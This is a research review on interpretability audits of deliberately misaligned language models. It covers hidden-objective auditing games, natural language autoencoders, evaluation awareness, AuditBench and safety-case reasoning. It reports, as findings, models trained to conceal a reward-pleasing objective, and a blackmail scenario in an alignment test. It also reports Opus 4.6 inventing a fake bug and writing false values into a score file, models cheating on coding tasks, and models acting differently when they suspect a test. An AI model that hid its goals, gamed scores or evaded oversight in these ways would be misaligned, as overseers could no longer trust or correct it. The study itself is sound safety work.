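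An agent can deceive strategically without saying anything false. Suppose it runs twenty tests, sees three fail, and reports that "seventeen tests passed" so that its operators will approve a release. The report is true, but the agent chose it to influence what the operators believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading truths from their target, and EleutherAI notes that current benchmarks rarely cover omissions or distorted reports.

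## How do the methods fare in audits of misaligned models?

Interpretability tools have helped auditors find some planted objectives, but most attempts fail. Methods that only prompt the model often do better. Success seems to depend heavily on how a model learned its objective. In released models, the tools have picked up the models' unstated suspicions that they were being tested. Researchers have corroborated those readings in several ways, but nobody can check them against what the model believes.

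The usual test is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit and another team tries to identify it. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the second. This avoids some of the labelling problems that affect deception probes, but only for objectives that someone deliberately trained into the model.

### A model that tries to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the group created it:

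1. They trained the model on text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The fictional study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The remaining biases show whether the model learned a general objective or only separate habits. One is a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model wrote more of these verses as training on the other biases progressed, even though nobody trained it to write them.

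*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One successful method was to inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks an activation down into a short list of active features.

Access to the training data mattered a great deal. In later experiments, AI agents conducting the audits could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE helped mainly by finding incriminating text. A model that developed a bad objective by itself might have no such text in its training data.

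Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs of the same model, using a transcoder that had also been trained on the invented documents. One feature represented the biases in the fictional study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only on passages about the study or its biases. They also tried 100 short questions and statements, and the feature was active on all of them in chat format but on only one without it. The model apparently represents reward-model biases in every conversation, even when they are irrelevant.

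These features also influence what the model writes. Suppressing them cut the probability of a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model told users to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56% of samples. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

By contrast, when asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly because general recipe features promoted the word directly. Training seems to have built a fixed habit alongside the general objective. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who traced only this answer could easily have missed the objective.

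### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. It consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the target on a text and save the activation h at one token and one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
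3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing h̄ gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8.

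The score doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish as the score rose. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

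Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor investigated the model that pleases reward models. The auditor succeeded if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations at points along the answer, and found one that described a known reward-model bias.

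This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. With a 12% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of including at least one success, though somebody would have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The auditors also benefited from earlier research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

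The NLA's training data excluded the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it retained what the target had learned from them. Auditors could also start a verbalizer from a copy of a real model. However, auditors who could only search the pretraining data found the fictional study almost immediately by looking for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing.

### Explanations that invent details

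The most serious fault of NLAs is that they make things up. The explanation for a couplet about a carrot quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations' claims about general themes were more reliable than their claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes claims about the model's thoughts.

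*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction score does not show that an explanation is accurate, because an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer names a certain king whenever a text concerns Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn that this name means "Korean court records" and rebuild the activation well, even if no king appears in the text. In practice, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of individual claims.

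Further training may make the problem worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training adds unsupported details while making explanations more useful for predicting behaviour. Two explanations can earn the same reward if the activations that fit them have the same average, even if they cover different ranges. The paper therefore proposes training the verbalizer against the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

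NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. This becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors of long agent runs have to choose which parts to use them on.

### Do released models know when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It can make safety tests misleading, and what models write is a poor guide to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

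Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model showed signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure for ordinary use of claude.ai was below 1%. In the destructive-actions test, the model never voiced suspicion.

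These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They can also be too low. In a blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the text did, because the randomly sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

Since nobody can observe the model's belief directly, the researchers changed things that ought to affect it:

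- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. Among 50 transcripts of internal coding sessions it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction derived from prompts that announce a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

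*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats these checks with the J-lens. A simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" responded to steering and realism in the same way. It also separated positions the NLA had flagged from other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the NLA. What the model recognises is less clear. Some explanations of SWE-bench transcripts include the benchmark's name, but a model could recognise a familiar problem format without thinking that anyone is judging its conduct. The destructive-action result is more relevant to safety because the suspicion of being tested might change how the model behaves in that case.

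NLA readings have also led to explanations that researchers could confirm by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph showed the same. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The NLA readings described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

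### J-lens readings in alignment tests

In one alignment test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens before the model wrote anything. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown announcement. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

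To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers deleted the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The model still refused in the other 93%, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a list of words alone, because deleting the directions changed a decision that matters for safety.

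The lens also showed suggestive words during a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. In another session, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

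Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on the model that pleases reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

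They found a similar signature in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. Much of this signature was present before the model had practised any cheating, when it had only read invented documents about it. Some of the words may therefore reflect the documents' subject rather than an intention to cheat.

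### A model that marks its own suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, while keeping any mention of evaluations out of its written reasoning. This gives every prompt a label for whether the model recognised an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every dataset where they tried this, so the symbol's use does depend on the idea of evaluation.

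They then tested whether probes, the J-lens and activation oracles could predict the symbol from earlier activations. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each tool, applied to the activation just before the model starts to reason.

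| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool worked on all four sets, even though each column shows the best of at least ten versions, which inflates the figures. The puzzles are a particularly weak test because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool could score well by picking up the prompt's format.

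The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model used it on more than 99% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original Qwen model voiced suspicion about the user's intent on 14% of the HarmBench prompts. The symbol therefore mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions, and a tool that detected suspicion about a harmful request would score worse for doing so. The study didn't test NLAs, so it doesn't contradict their results on Claude, but it shows that tools for reading evaluation awareness can fail on a new model.

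### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Auditing a single model can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

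An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box ones, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most successful tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second model write many text openings for the target to continue outside the chat format.

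White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped mainly on the easiest targets. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering the target towards honesty hurt the audits, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

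Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but it also found it in 15 with a black-box tool. On another model, the SAE showed features for programming competitions, which pointed towards its faked solutions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor.

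The failures show that a tool can perform poorly on a simple behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. They are not good evidence that the methods do worse as a computation gets longer, because flattery and political bias probably need few reasoning steps, and the same behaviour was easier or harder to find depending on how the model had learned it.

Black-box methods may also owe part of their lead to models that reveal what auditors are looking for. In audits of 163 models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box methods did better on models that mentioned their bias more readily, with a rank correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that controls whether models explain themselves truthfully, reports that black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were truthful. When models gave no explanation or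 a false one, some white-box methods helped, notably one that estimates how much each part of the input influences the output. These cases matter most because a scheming model would presumably not explain itself truthfully.

### How natural are planted objectives?

Planted objectives are probably easier to detect than most objectives that would arise by themselves. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although models with the same quirk were matched to show it about equally often, four interpretability methods gave very different results depending on how a model had been trained. Mixing the quirk into a realistic stage of the original training often made it harder to detect than the usual practice of adding it afterwards. The quirk was generally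 much harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model.

The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But the finding fits the audits of the model that pleases reward models. That model learned its objective from documents that named reward models and listed their biases, so the objective matched a concept that a tool could find and put into words. An objective learned from thousands of rewarded actions might not match any such concept.

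Interpretability tools have also performed poorly on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. The agent's predictions were no better with an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone.

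The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The missing information was a relation, as with the roles in "the doctor treats the nurse". The test suggests that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. It doesn't show that the tools would miss a hidden objective, since these models had none and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task.

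Planting a flaw can also make an audit unrealistically hard. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, which a model with a natural flaw might never have learned to do. The flaws in the coding model that Gurnee and colleagues examined were partly planted and partly natural. The model was first trained on planted documents about cheating, then in real training environments, where it developed broader misbehaviour that nobody had trained. The invented bug in the Opus 4.6 audit is closer still to a natural case, since nobody had trained the model to fake one. But the deception was visible in the transcript, so the lens helped the researchers understand a problem they had found without it.

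## Is the pattern real, or does it come from the cases researchers choose?

The choice of cases explains part of the pattern, but no study shows how much. Researchers reasonably start with tasks that suit their tools, which makes the methods look more reliable than they would be on an arbitrary task. A few studies vary the difficulty of the task while keeping the method and type of model the same. They find that the methods work somewhat less well on harder tasks, though part of the decline seems to come from how the researchers measured success.

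### Where selection enters a study

Selection begins when researchers choose a task. Segerie (2023) says in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that researchers studied induction heads "because they were easy to study". Segerie admits that the essay errs toward strong claims, but people who build interpretability tools describe the field in similar terms. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) write in *TinySQL* that circuit discovery has largely focused on small models and simple tasks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) report in *InterpBench* that the field has had great success on toy models, while in larger models researchers have found circuits for clearly defined subtasks.

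Researchers then choose prompts, often keeping only those that the model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. This filter removes more prompts from hard tasks than from easy ones. If a model solves only a fifth of the four-step problems, those may be the ones it could answer by a shortcut. Filters can also favour hard cases, as when the chess study kept only puzzles that a weaker network had failed to solve.

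The choice of metric also limits what a study can explain. The indirect-object study measures the difference between the logits for two names. Segerie points out that the study explains why GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why either name is a likely output in the first place.

A metric can also favour the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts.

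Part of the reason is that replacing the rest of the network changes the inputs to the components that remain. Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 selected errors by restoring some of the original signals. The type of replacement also mattered. In pairs they built by editing the known greater-than circuit, the error rate was 4.4% when the replacements were activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. A researcher who tried several replacements and reported the one that scored best could therefore get a better score without finding a better circuit. Researchers also have many methods to choose from. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) counts more than 80 in 140 mechanistic papers on syntax alone.

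Researchers are also more likely to pursue a behaviour they can explain neatly. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged this, estimating that their graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts. But a neat explanation can be false, as in the 2009 experiment that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its name. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

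Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple probe had some success predicting whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of an untrained language model. Some reported successes on easy tasks may therefore be false.

The last stage of selection is publication. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, and interpretability may differ from psychology, but the gap is large enough that published successes may be a poor guide to the success rate.

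### What selection does to a success rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that interpretability methods succeed on 60% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, and that 80% of the cases researchers study are easy. The pooled success rate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The pooled success rate of 50% is five times the 10% rate on hard cases. A developer who relied on the pooled rate when auditing a scheming model would expect one success in every two attempts on average, but would get one in ten. If 80% of the studied cases were hard instead, the pooled rate would be 20%, even though the methods would be no worse.

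In this example, hard cases really are harder for the method, and selection hides the problem. Selection can also create an apparent gap where none exists, if researchers select easy and hard cases differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method works on 30% of both easy and hard tasks. One team tries it on ten easy tasks and publishes only the three successes. Another team has to audit ten hard tasks that someone else chose, and it publishes all ten results. The published record then shows three successes out of three on easy tasks and three out of ten on hard ones.

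The published studies have some of this imbalance. Anthropic's researchers chose the Dallas example for publication, whereas Tan and colleagues started from failures on standard tests, and AuditBench scored every investigation. Comparing these studies would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

Publication bias can also make hard cases look easier. If 10 of 100 attempts on hard tasks succeed, and researchers publish all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, readers will see a 50% success rate instead of 10%. Nobody can work out the size or direction of the bias without knowing how many attempts went unpublished.

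### Four explanations of the same record

Interpretability's successes could be concentrated on easy, harmless computation for at least four reasons, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Methods weaken as computations become more complex | Success falls with difficulty within one model, even when the model answers correctly and researchers know the true mechanism |
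| The small open models that researchers study can't do hard tasks | The same method finds more on hard tasks in more capable models |
| Hard cases lack a known answer, so nobody can recognise success | Measured success on hard tasks rises to match easy ones once researchers plant the answer |
| Dangerous cases are rare | Results on dangerous cases are few and uncertain, but no worse than on harmless cases with the same structure |

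Some of the failures probably occurred because the models were weak. No method can find a plan in a model that doesn't plan ahead, and Gemma-2 2B didn't on a poem task. But weakness doesn't explain the circuit benchmark results, because Llama was least accurate at identifying indirect objects, yet the circuits for that task fitted best.

A known answer helps researchers score a result, but it doesn't necessarily make the mechanism easier to find. AuditBench's creators knew every hidden behaviour, and the auditors still missed many of them. Explanations can also be wrong on simple tasks. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. One team proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both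 teams' explanations were incomplete. A count of successes made in 2023 would have included the first explanation.

If dangerous cases are rare, we can learn little from a run of failures. A method that works half the time would fail on three independent cases in a row 12.5% of the time. Even five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

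These explanations can all be true at once. To find out how much each contributes, researchers need to test interpretability methods on hard tasks that have known answers and that the model can do.

### Networks that contain a known algorithm

Researchers can know how a network works by building it from a known program. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs written in a language called RASP into transformers. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which components carry out each step.

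In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover the program from a compiled transformer's weights. On 1,000 test programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. The programs had 5 to 12 lines, a good range for testing whether success falls with length, but the published results give only overall rates.

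Compiled transformers are also unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and, unlike trained networks, they don't pack several features into the same directions. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, rewarding the network when swapping part of the circuit changed the output as the original program predicted, and penalising it when swapping anything outside the circuit changed the output. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models, and in the example they examined, the weights are distributed much like an ordinary network's.

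InterpBench lets researchers compare the circuit a method finds with the true one instead of relying on faithfulness scores. However, its models are very small and each runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models won't work on the most advanced ones, but success on these models doesn't show that a method will work on advanced ones. Replacing the parts of a model outside its reference circuit with zeros also still affected the output, which they say may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true".

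### Does success fall as tasks get harder?

Harrasse and colleagues created a series of tasks in which a model turns an English request into SQL, the language of database queries. The first level asks for a column from a table, the second adds sorting, and the third adds counting and grouping. They trained a two-layer model with 33 million parameters on the third level and used edge attribution patching to find the important attention heads at each level. When they removed all the other heads, the recovered accuracy was 97.6% on the first level, 74.6% on the second and 78.3% on the third.

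The score fell sharply after the first level but did not fall after the second. A version of the model trained only on the first level scored 85.4% on that level, so changing the training alone moved the score by 12 points. The researchers also loosened their rule for keeping connections at the third level, from those that appeared in every batch of prompts to those that appeared in 80% of batches. When they built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, the score was 85.7% at the first level and 87.7% at the third, but the third-level circuit kept every MLP neuron while the first-level circuit kept only 846. The decline may therefore depend on the method.

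*Pando* reports a larger test. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a rule might be to buy a car if it is red and has enough horsepower. They kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time, so the remaining models could do even the hard tasks. An AI agent then saw ten examples of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without an interpretability tool.

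The table shows results for models that weren't trained to explain themselves. RelP (relevance patching) estimates how much each fact influenced a decision. The F1 score measures how well the agent identified the facts in the rule, and 100% is perfect.

| Facts in the rule | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy with RelP | F1, examples only | F1 with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
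| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

With four facts, the agent predicted decisions only a little better than guessing, even with the best tool. This result may not support the weak claim that methods do worse as computations become more complex, because a rule with four facts has 16 possible paths to an answer and ten examples can cover at most ten of them. Even an agent that knew exactly which facts mattered would have to guess some of the outcomes. The tool's contribution to identifying the facts grew from 6 points on the simplest rules to 23 on the most complex, so a tool can become more useful as a task gets harder even while the overall result gets worse.

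Attribution graphs gave little or no help at any level of rule complexity. Agents that used them scored 92.3% on one-fact rules and 57.2% on four-fact rules, no better than agents given only examples. Complexity alone can't explain this failure, because the graphs also failed to help on the simplest rules, although those left little room for improvement.

*Pando* also comes close to the matched comparison needed to test the strong claim, that danger itself makes interpretability fail. Some models decided whether to buy a car or choose a film, while others decided whether to violate a safety policy, depending on facts such as whether logging was off. The rules had the same structure, and the researchers saw no significant qualitative differences between the subjects. Training a model to give a false account of its rule also made little difference. Average accuracy with RelP was 78.7% with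 this training and 79.7% without it. This is evidence against the strong claim, but only for fixed rules with yes-or-no answers. The models didn't have to plan, and their training didn't reward them for hiding the rule from a tool. A rule with four facts also doesn't necessarily take four steps, because a network might check several facts at once.

### What if difficulty isn't the number of steps?

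In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report results for every task they tried, including the failures. They trained small transformers in the ordinary way, rewrote each one as a very long program, and removed everything not needed to reproduce the network's behaviour. They counted a result as a success if the shortened program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

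The method succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks. The best predictor of success was whether the network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, a sign that it had learned a general rule. When the network could do this, the method worked on all 8 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The method failed on all 6 tasks where the network couldn't handle longer inputs.

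More complex tasks didn't always give worse results. For the languages that required balanced brackets up to a maximum nesting depth, the method succeeded at depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3, and the shortest program was for depth 4. A large initial program didn't rule out success either. For finding the most common character in a string, the method reduced a four-layer network's full program from more than 16 million lines to three.

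Huang and colleagues think that the networks that failed to generalise probably contain no short program to find. That is plausible, and if so, those failures don't count against the method. The five failures on networks that did generalise are more informative, because some of those networks may contain a short program that the method missed. The networks were small and each learned a single task, so the finding may not extend to language models. If it does, a model that follows a systematic plan could be easier to explain than one that reaches the same harmful result through an unsystematic mix of habits.

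### A study that could settle the question

No study appears to have combined graded difficulty, known mechanisms, a full list of attempts, and hypotheses fixed in advance. Barez and colleagues still list benchmarks that cover recall, reasoning, and safety-relevant behaviour among the field's open problems.

Fixing hypotheses in advance matters because readers may not be able to detect selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. It finds that cherry-picked explanations can look just like ordinary variation, even to someone who knows a lot about how they were produced. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), interpretability researchers wrote down their statistical test and the wording of three possible conclusions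 before extending a pilot study from 40 neurons to 400. They also ruled out excluding any neurons later.

Publishing every attempt is useful only if other people can rerun the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the interpretability research tasks it checked, often because of problems loading models or setting up software.

A better test could train InterpBench-style networks of one size to run programs of two, four or eight steps, with each step depending on the one before. Each program would have a version about a harmless subject and a version about evading oversight. Researchers would keep every network that learned its program, apply one method with the same settings, and measure how much of the true circuit the method recovered. They would repeat the analysis on random networks and publish all the results. If recovery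 fell equally in both versions as the number of steps grew, this would support the weak claim and count against the strong one. If recovery were lower for the oversight version at the same number of steps, this would be the first good evidence that dangerous content itself makes a computation harder to interpret.

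## What may a safety case conclude when interpretability finds nothing?

When interpretability finds nothing, a safety case may conclude that a problem is less likely than it seemed before, but usually only slightly. How much less likely depends on the method's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a problem that is present. Nobody appears to have measured this for dangerous cognition in a released model. Anthropic's risk reports treat a clean interpretability result as one piece of evidence among several, and such a result doesn't justify much more weight than that.

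### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to use inside the company". The developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it can be wrong even if every test result is right.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star", because each level of AI capability brings new complexity that makes the same rigour hard to reach.

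Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has much the same structure, although it doesn't use the name. Its main claim is that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is very low but not negligible. Much of the argument concerns coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals a model would pursue consistently across many situations.

| Claim | Some of the evidence |
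|---|---|
| 1. A model trained in this way is unlikely to have such goals | Wide use of the similar Opus 4.5 without warning signs |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use, outside tests |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Careless errors on complex tasks; an 18% success rate at secretly completing side tasks under monitoring |
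| 4. The model has limited ability to reason without writing and to carry out long plans | Mathematics tests without written reasoning; a survey of staff |

A clean interpretability result is evidence for claim 2. It doesn't show that the model lacks a hidden goal, because a test that could never find one would also come back clean. Claim 3 has to fill that gap. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the first three claims sufficient on its own.

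### What a clean result does to the odds

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has a certain problem, and let s be the method's sensitivity. Assume for now that the method never raises a false alarm. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the problem and the method misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the model doesn't have the problem, which has probability 1 − p. After a clean result, therefore,

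probability of a problem = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

If p is 10% and s is 90%, this is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. If s is 25%, it is 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%. The table shows the remaining probability for three starting probabilities.

| Sensitivity | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 7.7% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
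| 99% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.43% |

Anthropic doesn't put numbers on its claims, but they correspond to the parts of this formula: claim 1 to p, claim 2 to the clean result, and claim 3 to s. The first column shows why it helps to keep the claims separate. A developer who starts with p at 1% and gets a clean result from a method with a sensitivity of 25% ends up at 0.75%. That figure is low almost entirely because p was already low before anyone looked inside the model.

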